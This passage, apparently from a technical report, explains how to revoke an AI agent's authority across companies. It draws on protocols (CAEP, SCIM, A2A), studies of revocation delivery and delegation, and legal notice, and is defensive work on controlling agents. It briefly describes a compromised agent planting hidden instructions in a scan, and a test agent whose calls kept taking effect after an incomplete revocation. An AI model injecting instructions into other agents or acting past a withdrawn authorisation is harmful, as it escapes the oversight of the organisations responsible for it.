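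| Supplier's agent | An entry on its list of senders; saved credentials; unanswered questions | Refuse new messages, delete the entry and credentials, and recheck the questions |

A counterpart's most urgent task is to refuse new requests from the removed agent. It must also delete its stored trust in the agent, or a new key for the old identity could restore the connection.

Counterparts need to check separately any requests from the agent that are still waiting when it is removed. Zhou and Zhang (2026) point out in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* that withdrawing an approval can invalidate a message still in a queue. Suppose the invoice agent asks the supplier's agent on Friday to reissue an invoice, and the company retires the agent on Saturday. On Monday, the supplier should ask the company whether it still wants the new invoice.

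The supplier can only ask questions if it knows whom to contact, so a removal notice should name a person at the company. It should also identify the agent, give the time of the removal and state whether the removal is permanent. Colleagues need the notice too, because a clerk used to getting messages from the invoice agent might believe an intruder who writes in its name.

### Specifications for sending the news

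The Shared Signals Framework is a standard way for one system to notify another of security events. The sender signs a short message, and the receiver checks the signature and decides how to respond. A companion standard, the Continuous Access Evaluation Profile (CAEP), defines events that affect a login or session, and a third specification, RISC, covers changes to accounts. The OpenID Foundation (2025) announced final versions of all three in September 2025, and it does not revise specifications once they are final.

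The CAEP event that best fits a revocation is session-revoked. *OpenID Continuous Access Evaluation Profile 1.0* (Cappalli and Tulshibagwale, 2025) lets the sender identify one session by its number or describe sessions by a combination of details, such as user, device and organisation, in which case the event applies to every session that matches. If ten copies of the invoice agent each have their own session, a message with one session number stops one copy, but a message that identifies the agent's account can stop all ten.

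The sender can include the time of the revocation and the reason for it, but there is no field for a contact person. The event covers only sessions, so the supplier can't learn from it that the agent has been permanently removed. RISC has separate events for disabled and deleted accounts, which come closer to indicating this.

Two products that both use CAEP may not work together, for example if they support different events. The OpenID Foundation's *CAEP Interoperability Profile* (2026) sets minimum requirements for three events, including session-revoked, but it is still a draft. According to the foundation's *Public Review Period for Proposed OpenID CAEP Interoperability Profile Final Specification* (2026), the working group decided on 15 September to revise the text and restart the reviews, which take 75 days in total before any vote.

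SCIM, the System for Cross-domain Identity Management, is a 2015 standard that lets an identity provider create, change and delete accounts in other systems. To remove an agent, the identity provider sends a request to delete the agent's account. The receiving system may keep the data, but it must respond to later requests about the account as if the account did not exist. SCIM's core covers only users and groups, so a company has to represent an agent as a user or use an extension. South recommends SCIM for managing agents centrally.

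Deleting an account through SCIM does not necessarily end an open session, so the company may also need to send a session-revoked event. The supplier would also have to let the company's identity provider manage accounts in the supplier's systems, and it has good reason to refuse.

*Global Token Revocation* (Parecki, 2026), a draft proposal for emergencies, would let a security tool or outside identity provider ask the server that issues tokens to revoke all of a user's existing tokens. The user must then log in again to get new ones. This hinders a thief who has only the tokens, but to stop the agent itself, the company must also disable its identity. Parecki submitted the draft as an individual, and it has no formal standing at the Internet Engineering Task Force. It expired at the end of August 2026.

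OpenID Provider Commands, still a draft in 2025, would let an identity provider send a service a signed instruction to suspend, reactivate or delete an account. Shared Signals is less direct, because the sender reports an event and the receiver decides how to respond. Direct commands suit the company's own systems better than the supplier's, for the same reason that SCIM does.

### Pushing, polling and waiting for expiry

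The company can push a revocation, sending it to each counterpart immediately, or the counterpart can poll, asking at regular intervals whether anything has changed. If neither happens, the agent keeps its access until its credential expires.

| Method | Speed | Cost | During an outage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push | Usually seconds | One message per counterpart, plus any retries | The counterpart misses the message and keeps accepting the agent until a retry succeeds |
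| Poll | Up to one interval | Constant requests, even when nothing has changed | The counterpart catches up the next time it gets through |
| Expiry | Up to the credential's remaining life | No revocation messages, but frequent renewals if credentials are short-lived | Revoked agents stop on time, but healthy agents may also stop because they cannot renew |

If the supplier polls every 10 seconds, an agent that makes 100 calls a minute can make about 17 calls before the supplier finds out about the revocation. But polling that often takes 8,640 requests a day, and nearly all of them return nothing new.

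*Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt* (Liu, Yu and Zhang, 2026) compared ten methods of delivering revocations in a simulation of 1,000 gateways. When an operator withheld revocations from 20% of the gateways, simple pushing reached only the other 80%. Polling a signed log every 10 seconds reached all 1,000, but each gateway let through an average of about 51 calls after the revocation.

The best results came from pushing combined with a repair system that let gateways get a missed revocation from one another or from a log. This reached every gateway and let through fewer than one call per gateway. It needed about eight messages per gateway, compared with six for polling and 600 for checking with a central service before every call. If gateways refused calls whenever the central check failed, legitimate users lost 20% of their availability.

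Liu and colleagues set a limit of 8.1 messages per gateway before the test. When the operator cut off half the gateways, pushing with repair needed 9.5 messages per gateway and so failed, although it still let through fewer than two calls per gateway. A company with only a few gateways would hardly notice the extra messages. All these figures come from simplified models of the methods, so they are a poor guide to how particular products perform.

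Setting up polling does not automatically repair a failed push. Liu and colleagues tested this with Keycloak, an open-source identity server. In one test, the receiver acknowledged a pushed revocation but did not pass it on to its gateway. Keycloak recorded the message as delivered and no longer held it for collection by polling, and the gateway allowed all 225 test calls. In another test, the receiver polled from the start. Its gateway accepted calls until the receiver collected the revocation, and then refused all 225.

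The company could therefore push revocations to the supplier for speed and also publish a list of revoked agents that the supplier checks every few minutes, whether or not it has acknowledged a push. If both fail, expiry limits the damage.

### Agents that contact each other directly

Agents at different companies can exchange messages through Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol Google introduced in 2025. Each agent publishes a description of itself, and others contact it directly after authenticating. *SAGA* (Syros, Suri and colleagues, 2025) criticised the protocol because it had no central registry and no way to specify or enforce which agents may contact which.

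A2A has since reached version 1.0.0, but according to Liu and colleagues, the basic specifications of A2A and MCP still lack a complete procedure for revocation. Zhou and Zhang find that A2A standardises authentication and broad permissions rather than permission for particular operations. So A2A can help the supplier's agent establish who is writing, but the company needs another way to announce that it has removed the invoice agent. Taking down the invoice agent's public description helps only if the supplier's agent looks for the description again.

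Syros and colleagues propose an architecture, SAGA, that separates permission to make contact from permission for later requests. If the company and the supplier used it, their agents would connect as follows:

1. The supplier registers its agent with a central service called the Provider. It also submits a contact policy, which sets who may contact the agent and how many one-time keys each caller may receive.
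2. The invoice agent asks the Provider for access to the supplier's agent. If the policy allows this, the Provider gives it a single one-time key and deducts the key from its allowance.
3. The invoice agent presents the key to the supplier's agent and receives an access token, which has an expiry time and a maximum number of requests.
4. The invoice agent attaches the token to each request. The supplier's agent checks the token itself, without contacting the Provider.

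To block the invoice agent, the supplier changes the contact policy so that the Provider gives the agent no more keys. This may not stop the agent from using a token it already has. Syros and colleagues treat the token as unusable in their security analysis once the supplier has removed the agent from the policy, but the checks they list for each request cover only whom the token was for, whether it has expired and how many requests remain. With those checks alone, an agent holding a new 50-request token could send 50 more requests after being blocked. The supplier's agent should therefore also discard any tokens it has issued to the invoice agent.

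The company can deactivate its own agent at the Provider, but neither company can deactivate the other's. This stops a business from shutting down a competitor's agents. It also means that the supplier can protect only itself if it discovers that the invoice agent is misbehaving. The company's other suppliers have to find out separately.

Syros and colleagues tested SAGA against eight kinds of attack, and it blocked seven. In the eighth, an attacker with a valid token could continue until the token ran out. SAGA added 0.165 seconds to tasks that otherwise took at least 28 seconds, so the delay is unlikely to be an obstacle.

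Agreeing on a Provider may be harder. Both companies have to register with the same Provider and trust it to apply their policies, and it can see which agents contact each other. Syros and colleagues believe SAGA could work with several Providers, but somebody would first have to design the protocols between them.

### Six stages of a revocation

After sending a revocation, the company needs to know whether it worked. Liu and colleagues distinguish six stages:

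| Stage | What has happened |
|---|---|
| C0 | The issuer, such as the identity provider, has recorded the revocation |
| C1 | The sending system has put a signed message in its queue |
| C2 | The receiving system has acknowledged the message |
| C3 | The receiving system has verified the message and stored it permanently |
| C4 | Every gateway concerned has started refusing the agent and has issued a receipt |
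| C5 | None of the agent's blocked actions has taken effect during a set period after the revocation |

They count a revocation as complete only if

C0 ∧ (C4 for every gateway) ∧ (C5 for every gateway),

where ∧ means "and". Stages C1 to C3 show that the message is making progress, but they are not part of the test for completion.

Liu and colleagues prove that no program can reliably recognise a complete revocation from evidence that ends at C3 if messages can still get lost after that stage. Two revocations can have identical records up to C3 but end differently. In one, every gateway receives the update and refuses the agent. In the other, one gateway misses the update and lets an invoice through. A program with only those records must give the same answer for both, so "complete" would be wrong for the revocation that let the invoice through, and "not complete" would be wrong for the one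 that worked.

The company can avoid this problem by collecting evidence from C4 and C5, or by relying on a stronger assumption. For example, if gateways refuse an agent when they stop receiving fresh confirmations, as with Deochake's heartbeats, a lost message cannot let the agent keep its access. The proof does not apply to a system that reliably works this way.

C4 receipts are not enough either, because an agent may act before a gateway issues its receipt or bypass the gateway. The evidence for C5 should therefore come from the place where the action would take effect. For the invoice agent, the engineer would search the accounting system for entries made after the revocation instead of relying on the gateway's log of refused calls.

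Even C5 covers only the gateways on the company's list, and only the calls and period the company chose to watch. If the company forgot to list a gateway, the revocation can look complete while the agent still has access. The gateways in the registration record are a good starting point for the list.

Liu and colleagues built a program that applies their test and checked it against eight constructed cases, only one of which was a complete revocation. Counting a revocation as complete at C3 wrongly passed the other seven cases, and counting it as complete at C4 wrongly passed five. The program classified all eight correctly. Because they designed both the program and the cases, this result shows only that the program follows its rules and is not evidence about real incidents.

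### The experiment with eight gateways

Liu and colleagues then tested whether a revocation could reach C3 while an agent's calls still took effect. They rented 16 machines in one of Amazon's cloud regions. Eight were gateways, and the others ran the identity server, two receivers, the services the agent could use and the test equipment. Receiver A passed revocations on to gateways 1 to 4, and receiver B to gateways 5 to 8.

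The experiment consisted of 30 blocks, each with a normal revocation, a revocation with a fault, and a recovery. In each phase, the researchers sent the same 225 calls. Each call would create a harmless file or database entry if a gateway let it through. To cause the fault, the researchers used a firewall rule that stopped receiver B from updating its four gateways. Receiver B could still receive revocations, and the gateways could still receive calls. For the recovery, the researchers removed the rule and let receiver B finish the update.

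Every block gave the same result:

| Phase | Receiver B acknowledged and stored the revocation | Receipts from its four gateways | Calls that took effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Yes | 4 | 0 of 225 |
| Fault | Yes | 0 | 112 of 225 |
| Recovery | Yes | 4 | 0 of 225 |

Over the 30 blocks, 3,360 calls took effect after the identity server received confirmation that both receivers had the revocation. Half of these calls created files and half created database entries. The researchers repeated all 30 blocks on a second set of 16 machines and got identical totals.

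The share of calls that took effect, 49.78%, depends on how many gateways the researchers cut off, and doesn't estimate how often revocations fail in industry. They distributed the 225 calls evenly among eight gateways, and the four they cut off received 112 of them. If they had cut off only one gateway, 28 or 29 calls would have taken effect, or about 13%.

It also doesn't show that Keycloak is defective, because Keycloak correctly recorded that the receiver had accepted the message. The researchers had built the receivers and gateways themselves, but they found the same gap after replacing the gateways' decision software with Open Policy Agent, a widely used program by other developers. In that smaller test on one machine, 112 of 225 calls again took effect.

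### The test with a live agent

Liu and colleagues fixed the calls in these experiments in advance, but a real agent can respond to a refusal by trying another tool, changing its plan or giving up. They therefore also tested an agent from MCPMark, a public benchmark for tool use. The agent ran on GPT-4.1 mini, an older OpenAI model, and attempted each of ten file and database tasks twice under each condition. After the agent's first tool call, the researchers revoked its access and waited for both receivers to confirm the revocation.

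When the revocation reached only the receivers, the agent made another 344 calls across 18 of the 20 runs. All of them got through, and they caused 145 changes to files or databases. When the revocation also reached the gateways, the agent made another 31 calls across 17 of the 20 runs, but the gateways refused them all and nothing changed.

Agents often stopped early when their calls were refused but could carry on with their tasks when calls succeeded, so the difference between 31 and 344 calls does not mean that the agent became more aggressive. Some agents with working access changed nothing, so a failed revocation makes harm possible but not certain. The agent was also not very capable, as only 4 of the 60 runs in the main test passed the benchmark's own checks. A stronger agent might keep looking for another way in after a refusal.

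In a study of 204 task runs from the same benchmark, a risk-based schedule also failed to reduce harm or unauthorised effects compared with treating all cases alike. The researchers had expected it to reduce both by at least 30%. The estimates were slightly worse for the risk-based schedule, although the uncertainty was large. This work therefore gives a company no evidence for notifying some counterparts later because they seem less risky.

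### Agreements between companies

An administrator can order every system inside her company to refuse the invoice agent, but she cannot do this at the supplier. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes this loss of control. When several organisations use agents in a shared environment, each can govern only its own part, so they need common rules.

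The law may also hold the company responsible for what the agent does after its removal. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) explain in *Law at the Speed of AI* that under common law, a person or company that has presented an agent as authorised can revoke that authority and still be bound to someone who deals with the agent in good faith and has not heard of the revocation. They cite *Drew v Nunn*, an English case from 1879, in which a man was bound by his agent's dealings with a trader who did not know the agent's authority had ended.

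Blycha and colleagues apply this rule to AI agents. Suppose a forgotten copy of the invoice agent accepts a price increase the day after the company retires the agent. If the supplier had no notice of the retirement, it could argue that the company must pay the higher price. Telling the supplier promptly therefore protects the company legally as well as technically.

The two companies can reduce the uncertainty in their contract. Useful terms include:

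- where each company sends revocations, and how soon the other must apply them
- what counts as confirmation, such as receipts from all the gateways concerned
- when a revocation counts as notice
- who pays for losses before that moment, and up to what amount
- whom to contact about unanswered requests
- whether the recipient must inform its own subcontractors.

The companies may disagree about when a revocation counts as notice. Blycha and colleagues suggest that a contract could set this at the moment the sender records the revocation. This gives a clear time, but the supplier would bear the risk of a message it had not yet received. The supplier would probably prefer the moment of receipt, which gives the sender a reason to make sure its messages arrive. They could compromise by having notice take effect on receipt, or after a fixed number of minutes if the supplier's system is offline.

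Blycha and colleagues also allow for time for a business to correct a breach before a revocation takes effect. This delay is reasonable in a dispute over an unpaid fee, but it would be dangerous if an intruder controlled the agent, so the contract should let either company suspend an agent immediately. If a complete stop would cause large losses, the company can narrow the agent's permissions instead.

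A company can also refuse to deal with unregistered agents. In the system Blycha and colleagues propose, a registry links each agent to a legally responsible person or company. The supplier's software checks the agent's credential against a signed registry record and refuses agents without such a record. An unregistered copy of the invoice agent could not then do business with the supplier, even if it kept running on somebody's computer.

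This rule works only if the supplier applies it to every request and keeps its copy of the registry current. It might also exclude small businesses whose agents are harmless but unregistered. Blycha and colleagues have not tested their system in practice. They also acknowledge that legislation would have to settle whether a registry entry counts as notice to people who have not signed a contract.

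No contract or protocol can update a system that cannot be reached. If the supplier's server has lost its connection, the company can keep resending the revocation, but the server will act on its old information until a message gets through or the agent's credential expires. Blycha and colleagues therefore treat the credential's expiry date as the latest point at which an unreached counterparty can rely on it. This limit holds only if the supplier's software checks the date.

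The company controls its own side of the connection. It can block messages between the two agents at its own gateway, refuse automatic bookings that result from them and have a clerk phone the supplier. The clerk should ask for written confirmation of when the supplier stopped accepting the invoice agent, in case the companies later disagree about a price.

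## Which other agents lose authority, and what happens to unfinished work?

When the company retires the invoice agent, it also has to decide what happens to the agents that received permissions from it. The document-reading agent is a difficult case because it works for two departments. Both the invoice agent and an ordering agent, which the purchasing department uses to check delivery notes, give it permission to open files in the company's scan archive. If a document is in a foreign language, the document-reading agent passes the permission on to a translation agent that an outside agency runs.

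An administrator could withdraw the permission from every agent below the invoice agent. This works if delegation forms a tree, in which each agent gets its authority from only one other. But here it would stop both the document-reading agent and the translation agent, and the purchasing department would lose a service nobody meant to take away. Removing authority from agents that should have kept it is called over-revocation.

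Under-revocation is the opposite mistake. Suppose the purchasing department did not use the document-reading agent, so the translation agent's permission came only through the invoice agent. An administrator who searched the company's own registry would find the document-reading agent and cut it off, but she would miss the translation agent, because it is in the agency's registry, and it could go on opening scans.

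### The rule for a withdrawn delegation

Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, proposed a rule in August 2026 that avoids both mistakes. An agent keeps a permission as long as at least one unbroken chain of valid delegations connects it to a trusted source, such as the company's own approval. When somebody withdraws a delegation, the agents that lose the permission are exactly those that had such a chain before and have none afterwards:

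T(e) = reach(G) ∖ reach(G ∖ {e})

Here, G is the network of agents and delegations, e is the withdrawn delegation, and reach(G) is the set of agents that a chain from a trusted source can reach. The sign ∖ means "without". T(e) is therefore the set of agents that were connected to a trusted source only through e.

The example has four agents and five delegations:

- company → invoice agent
- company → ordering agent
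- invoice agent → document-reading agent
- ordering agent → document-reading agent
- document-reading agent → translation agent

The rule gives these results:

| Withdrawn delegation | Agents a chain can still reach | Agents that lose the permission |
|---|---|---|
| Company → invoice agent | Ordering, document-reading, translation | Invoice |
| Invoice agent → document-reading agent | All four | None |
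| Document-reading agent → translation agent | Invoice, ordering, document-reading | Translation |
| Both delegations to the document-reading agent | Invoice, ordering | Document-reading, translation |

Retiring the invoice agent therefore removes only the invoice agent. Withdrawing everything below it would have stopped two other agents needlessly.

The company has to apply the rule to each permission separately. If the ordering agent had let the document-reading agent open only delivery notes, the document-reading agent would keep that permission but lose access to scanned invoices.

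How the company issues credentials also matters. Blycha and colleagues propose a legal scheme in which revoking an agent's authority invalidates every credential derived from it, including those of its sub-agents, whether or not the agent cooperates. The purchasing department is unaffected if the document-reading agent has a separate credential for each department. If the agent uses one credential for both departments, the company must issue a new one for purchasing before it revokes the old one.

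### Why two withdrawals cannot be added together

Suppose the company replaces its accounting and purchasing software on the same weekend and withdraws both the invoice agent's and the ordering agent's delegations to the document-reading agent. The document-reading and translation agents both lose the permission, because neither has a valid chain left. A program that examines each withdrawal separately will miss this. Each time, it will find that the document-reading agent is still connected through the other delegation, so it will list no agents as having lost the permission.

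The program can avoid the mistake by deleting both delegations from the network before it checks which agents are still connected. It can also process them one at a time, as long as it deletes the first before it examines the second.

Liu and colleagues tested 39,991 combinations of two to four withdrawals in 200 randomly generated networks. Adding the separate results for each withdrawal missed at least one agent in about 21% of cases. The researchers chose combinations in which every withdrawal affected the same agent, so the error rate would probably be lower for arbitrary combinations. But a company is most likely to withdraw many delegations at once during a security incident, when a missed agent could do the most harm.

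### How well the rule worked in tests

Liu and colleagues tested VERA on workflows built with LangGraph, an open-source framework for connecting agents. They ran each of 25 combinations of workflow and input 20 times, which produced 500 traces (records of which agent had called which) with 2,000 delegations in total. In 13 of the 25 combinations, at least one agent received authority from more than one other agent. In 8, agents from different organisations shared an agent.

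The researchers then replayed the traces and withdrew one delegation at a time. In 320 cases, a shared agent still had another valid source of authority. VERA's rule preserved the agent every time, while withdrawing everything below the delegation removed it every time. Over 1,960 withdrawals, withdrawing everything below the delegation gave the correct result 35.7% of the time, and stopping at the organisation's boundary did so 49% of the time. Stopping at the boundary missed at least one agent in all 880 cases where an agent outside it should have lost authority.

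The perfect score confirms only that the researchers' program follows VERA's rule, because they used that rule to define the correct result. The repeated runs add little, since each repetition of a workflow produced the same network. The test therefore had effectively 25 cases, all designed by the researchers.

The figures for shared agents are more useful, and software by other developers gives them some support. Liu and colleagues extracted 47 networks from 28 LangGraph applications, and 31 of these networks contained a step that could follow more than one other step. However, the networks show the order in which parts of a program can run, not who gave authority to whom. Sharing still seems common enough for a company to plan for it, but nobody has measured how common it is in working systems.

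The calculation takes about two thousandths of a second for 2,000 agents. The translation agency cannot see the company's whole network, so VERA lets the company send it a signed proof that the result is correct. The proof contains one valid chain for each agent that keeps its permission. For each agent that loses it, the proof contains the complete list of delegations the agent had accepted, signed by the organisation that runs the agent. A dishonest sender cannot cut off the ordering agent's helper by leaving the ordering agent's delegation off the list, because the shortened list would not match the signature. In one test, all 40 attempts to do this failed.

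The proof was still about two thirds the size of the full network, and companies may not want to disclose that much about who works with whom. The proof also covers only the revocations its recipient has received, so the company still has to deliver revocations.

### When a wider cut is justified

VERA's rule suits a company that wants to end one working relationship. But if an intruder has stolen the document-reading agent's key, the company should cut off that agent completely, regardless of which agents delegated to it. The ordering agent will then lose its document reader too, but otherwise the intruder could keep opening scans on the purchasing department's authority. If the intruder has the key an organisation uses to sign all its delegations, Liu and colleagues consider it appropriate to cut off every agent that organisation runs.

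South gives another reason to remove authority from many agents at once. Agents can pass on authority repeatedly and work very quickly, so one compromised agent can affect a whole group of sub-agents before anybody notices.

A compromised agent can also harm other agents without giving them any authority. An intruder who controlled the invoice agent might have sent the document-reading agent a scan with hidden instructions, which it might have saved in its memory. Under VERA's rule, the document-reading agent rightly keeps its permission because the ordering agent's delegation is still valid, but it may no longer be safe to use. The company should suspend the document-reading agent, inspect its memory and then restore the purchasing department's access.

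Some sub-agents may be switched off during the revocation and return days later with a permission that looks valid. In Zhu and Wang's scheme for self-modifying agents, a checkpoint examines an agent's whole line of descent before each protected action. It refuses the action if any ancestor has lost authority that the agent depends on, even if the sub-agent was never notified of the revocation.

### When two approvals are needed

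VERA's rule assumes that one valid delegation is enough, which is wrong for permissions that need joint approval. For example, the document-reading agent might be allowed to open files with suppliers' bank details only if both the accounts and purchasing departments agree. If accounts withdraws its agreement, the permission should end immediately, but VERA's rule would preserve it because a chain through purchasing still exists.

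If a permission needs any two of three approvals, the program has to count how many are still valid. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, use a more general method. For each piece of work, they record every smallest set of approvals that would be enough to permit it:

- Either department is enough: {accounts}, {purchasing}
- Both must agree: {accounts, purchasing}

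If the accounts department's approval ends, the program crosses out every set that contains accounts. With the first arrangement, {purchasing} can still support the work. The work has to stop with joint approval, because no sets are left.

Zhu and Wang also record which set each piece of work is using. If the document-reading agent is processing a scan on the accounts department's authority and that authority is cancelled, the agent cannot continue just because the purchasing department might also have allowed the work. The company has to make a new decision under the purchasing department's approval, for the same task and with no wider permissions. Otherwise, anybody could keep using a cancelled approval by passing the work through a shared agent and changing its label.

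### Work that continues after the agent stops

Suppose the company retires the invoice agent on a Saturday. The agent may have left behind several kinds of unfinished work:

| Unfinished work | Example | Why it can continue |
|---|---|---|
| Queued message | 30 bookings waiting for an overnight import | The queue has already accepted them |
| Scheduled job | A monthly reminder to suppliers | A timer starts it without the agent |
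| Reservation | A 2% discount that the supplier's agent is holding until Friday | The supplier is waiting for an answer |
| Sub-task | 12 scans with the document-reading agent | Another agent is doing the work |
| Passed-on credential | A token for opening one of the scans | The translation agent has its own copy |

Stopping an agent can start new work. *Safe AI Evaluation* (2026) gives the example of a program that starts a task when it stops receiving a regular signal from an agent. The company might have a similar program that starts a backup copy of the invoice agent if the main copy crashes. The engineer has to disable this program before he stops the agent, or the backup will take over the bookings. With Deochake's heartbeat credentials, by contrast, an agent loses its access when the signal is lost.

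It is hard to find all the work an agent has started or delegated after the agent is retired. *Safe AI Evaluation* recommends recording this work as it happens, including scheduled tasks and the permissions they use, and preventing agents from changing the records. A company that starts keeping records only on the day it retires the agent has to search every connected system and may miss some.

### Why cancellation is only a request

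A2A and the tasks extension of MCP both let a program cancel a task it has given to another system, but Zhu and Wang point out that this is only a request and doesn't guarantee that the work has stopped. In A2A, the receiving agent tries to cancel the task. In MCP, the task's recorded status may lag behind the actual work.

The protocols could hardly guarantee more, because the effect of a cancellation depends on how far the task has got. If the invoice agent has only proposed a booking, the accounting system can discard it. Once the system has accepted the booking, the booking may be in a queue that survives a restart. A running task may have given credentials to other agents, and one that is nearly finished may write its entry just as the cancellation arrives.

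Even within one program, a tool running in a separate thread can finish its action after it is cancelled, as happened in Khan's tests of agent frameworks.

A reply to a cancellation should therefore state what happened. IETF's *Agent Control Delivery Evidence* (2026), a draft without formal standing, distinguishes four outcomes at the point where an instruction has to be enforced: the instruction was applied, it was refused, it had no effect, or the outcome is unknown. The draft also separates the state of the task from its effect on the business. The supplier's agent may truthfully report that it has stopped the task of reissuing an invoice, even though it sent the new invoice a minute earlier.

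A company needs separate evidence of what happened to each sub-task. *Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) proposes a way to control agents that set their own intermediate goals. Under this proposal, a goal counts as closed only after all the sub-goals it requires have closed. Cancelling a goal prevents future actions but does not prove that the goal closed successfully. If the invoice agent asked for 12 scans and the document-reading agent passed two to the translation agency, the company needs evidence of what happened to those two as well.

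### Establishing that no work can continue

In September 2026, Zhu and Wang proposed a protocol for establishing that a withdrawn approval can no longer cause anything new to happen. They call this condition quiescence. The agent's other approvals, and other agents' work, can continue. For the invoice agent, the protocol would work as follows:

1. **Close the source of authority.** At 10:00, the company permanently records that the invoice agent's approval has ended. From then on, nobody can use it to issue, extend or pass on a permission. The same record fixes the list of services to check and the list of messages that the agent has already sent to other systems.
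2. **Find the work that depends on it.** A coordinating program looks up which approval each piece of work is using. It includes scans that the document-reading agent is processing for the invoice agent, but leaves out those it is processing for the ordering agent.
3. **Put a barrier at each service.** The barrier refuses every action that relies on the ended approval. If the accounting system's barrier is in place at 10:02, the system refuses a booking that arrives at 10:03. It may have accepted one at 10:01, after the approval ended, and that booking stands. The system must issue a receipt for it once the barrier is in place.
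4. **Account for every transfer.** Each message between systems has its own number, and the program needs to know whether the recipient accepted it, refused it or let it expire.
5. **Collect a report from each service.** The service signs a statement about its barrier, its open work, the actions it accepted earlier and the messages it sent or received.
6. **Combine the reports.** The result is "finished", "not finished" or "unknown".

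The barrier is necessary because closing the source of authority does not immediately affect every service. The queue may already have permission to deliver its 30 bookings and could do so without another check. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) similarly argues that, for a single action, an agent's authority must be valid when the effect becomes permanent, even if it was valid when the agent planned the action. For an invoice, this means checking the approval when the accounting system writes the entry.

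Zhu and Wang compare the times of a booking and a barrier only within the accounting system's own log, so the company doesn't need perfectly synchronised clocks on all its machines.

Numbering the messages also prevents the program from concluding that all work is finished while a message is still in transit. Suppose the invoice agent's machine sends a scan to the document-reading agent and then reports that it has no work left. At the same moment, the document-reading agent reports that it has no work either, because the scan has not arrived. Both reports are true, but the scan still has to be read. Comparing the totals sent and received might not reveal the missing scan if another message has been counted twice, so the program has to match each message by its number.

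The result is "finished" only if the set of reports is complete, the barriers work everywhere, and there is an explanation for each piece of work and each message. If even one item is known to be open, the result is "not finished", whatever other information is missing. If no item is known to be open but some of the evidence is missing, the result is "unknown". Waiting without a response, for however long, does not change "unknown" to "finished".

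Some services may never provide enough evidence. If the supplier's system offers no way to list or block the invoice agent's open requests, no program can tell from outside whether the system holds no requests or one due to run next week, so a program should report "unknown". The company can then isolate the connection or phone the supplier, but Zhu and Wang do not let it record the result as "finished" merely because a deadline has passed.

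"Finished" can also apply when the agent hasn't completed its job. For example, invoices may still be waiting for somebody to book them, as long as the ended approval can no longer be used to book them.

### The 17 tests

Zhu and Wang tested their protocol in 17 cases and got the expected outcome in all of them. The most informative cases compared different ways of stopping an action that a program had already scheduled:

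| Measures taken | Cases | Scheduled action |
|---|---|---|
| Cancel the task | 2 | Took effect |
| Cancel the task and close the source of authority | 1 | Took effect |
| Cancel the task, close the source and add a barrier | 2 | Refused |
| Close the source and add a barrier, then restart the system or use an outdated process | 2 | Refused |

In the first three rows, the program confirmed the cancellation before attempting the action. The action was the same each time, so the barrier determined the result. The outdated process in the last row started before the approval ended, but it had to load the current records before acting, so it could not rely on its old information.

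The other ten cases included missing evidence, messages still on their way, work that moved to a different approval, and an attempt to use only half of a joint approval. Of all 17 cases, the program reported "finished" in six, "not finished" in three and "unknown" in two. The remaining six tested cancellation alone or whether the program rejected invalid requests, and produced none of these results.

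A separate checking program agreed with all 17 outcomes. The researchers also falsified 44 records and recalculated the digests so that the records looked intact, and the program rejected all 44.

These tests show that the program can carry out the protocol, but they give little evidence of how it would work in a company. Zhu and Wang chose the cases and wrote both programs. Everything ran locally, without a real A2A agent, MCP service or outside company, and the "actions" were harmless entries in a file. Their mathematical proof covers many more situations than the tests, but it assumes that the list of services is complete and that nobody can get around the barriers.

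The protocol would also need many software suppliers to cooperate, because each service has to be able to list its open work, refuse actions whose approval has ended and sign a report. A company can start with the systems where a late action would do the most harm. For the invoice agent, this is the accounting system, and a barrier there is useful even if the translation agency cannot provide one.

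### What evidence of closure should cover

Moon Lee's *From Revocation to Closure* (2026), a technical note from the RISU Institute, covers the evidence needed when an organisation decommissions an agent. According to Zhu and Wang, Lee divides this evidence into authority, execution, commitments and operational state, and checks it against a specification the organisation wrote in advance. Lee's method checks submitted evidence, and Zhu and Wang's own protocol produces evidence by closing the approval and putting up barriers, so a company could use the two together.

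For the invoice agent, the company's specification might require the following:

- **Authority:** no agent can still use a permission that depended only on the invoice agent.
- **Execution:** no copy, sub-task or scheduled job is running.
- **Commitments:** a named person has settled or taken over every promise to a supplier.
- **Operational state:** no saved instruction, shared memory or changed setting can restart the work or influence another agent.

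Security staff can probably collect most of the evidence about authority and execution from technical records. They are less likely to know about commitments an agent has made. If the invoice agent emailed a supplier promising to pay by Friday, the mail server processed that email like any other, so somebody in the accounts department has to recognise the promise.

### What the company cannot recall

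Revocation applies only to future actions. If an agent emailed a supplier on Friday, retiring it on Saturday does not remove the email from the supplier's mailbox. *Safe AI Evaluation* notes that when an agent has changed another organisation's system or sent information outside its test environment, shutting it down may not undo the effect.

A clerk can sometimes compensate for an action by reversing a wrong booking, asking a supplier to return a payment or sending a correction. Zhu and Wang treat compensation as a separate piece of work that needs its own authorisation. The clerk should therefore use her own permissions instead of briefly reactivating the invoice agent to correct its own entries. This is slower if there are hundreds of wrong entries, so the company could then approve another program only for the corrections, without permission to create ordinary bookings.

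Whether the agent's last actions need checking depends on why it was removed. If the company retires it because of new accounting software, its last bookings are as valid as the earlier ones. If an intruder had control of it, the clerks need to check everything it did since the break-in, including actions that appear routine. The receipts in Zhu and Wang's protocol help by identifying the actions that a service accepted before its barrier was in place, but they do not show whether an action was sensible.

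Retiring the agent also doesn't release the company from agreements the agent made. Under Blycha and colleagues' scheme, the document that revokes an agent's authority also determines the legal status of its earlier acts and of anything it attempts afterwards. The company should say in this document which agreements it still recognises.

### Who takes over open commitments

In a planned retirement, the agent can finish some of its work first. Kovrr, which sells risk-management software, recommends stopping new work, letting the agent complete what it has started, redirecting any requests that still arrive, and only then revoking its credentials. The advice comes from the vendor's blog and has no test results behind it, but the order is sensible for an agent that the company trusts. For example, the engineer would stop new invoices from reaching the invoice agent on Wednesday and suspend it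 on Saturday.

That order would be dangerous if the agent were compromised, because the agent would keep its access for three more days. The company should suspend a compromised agent immediately and have people sort out the unfinished work.

If a service has to continue without a break, *Safe AI Evaluation* recommends that a trusted replacement take over before the agent stops. To prevent an invoice from being booked twice, the engineer can prepare and test the replacement without giving it permission to book, then transfer that permission in one step, as in Zhu and Wang's ledger. Alternatively, he can divide the invoices between the two agents by date.

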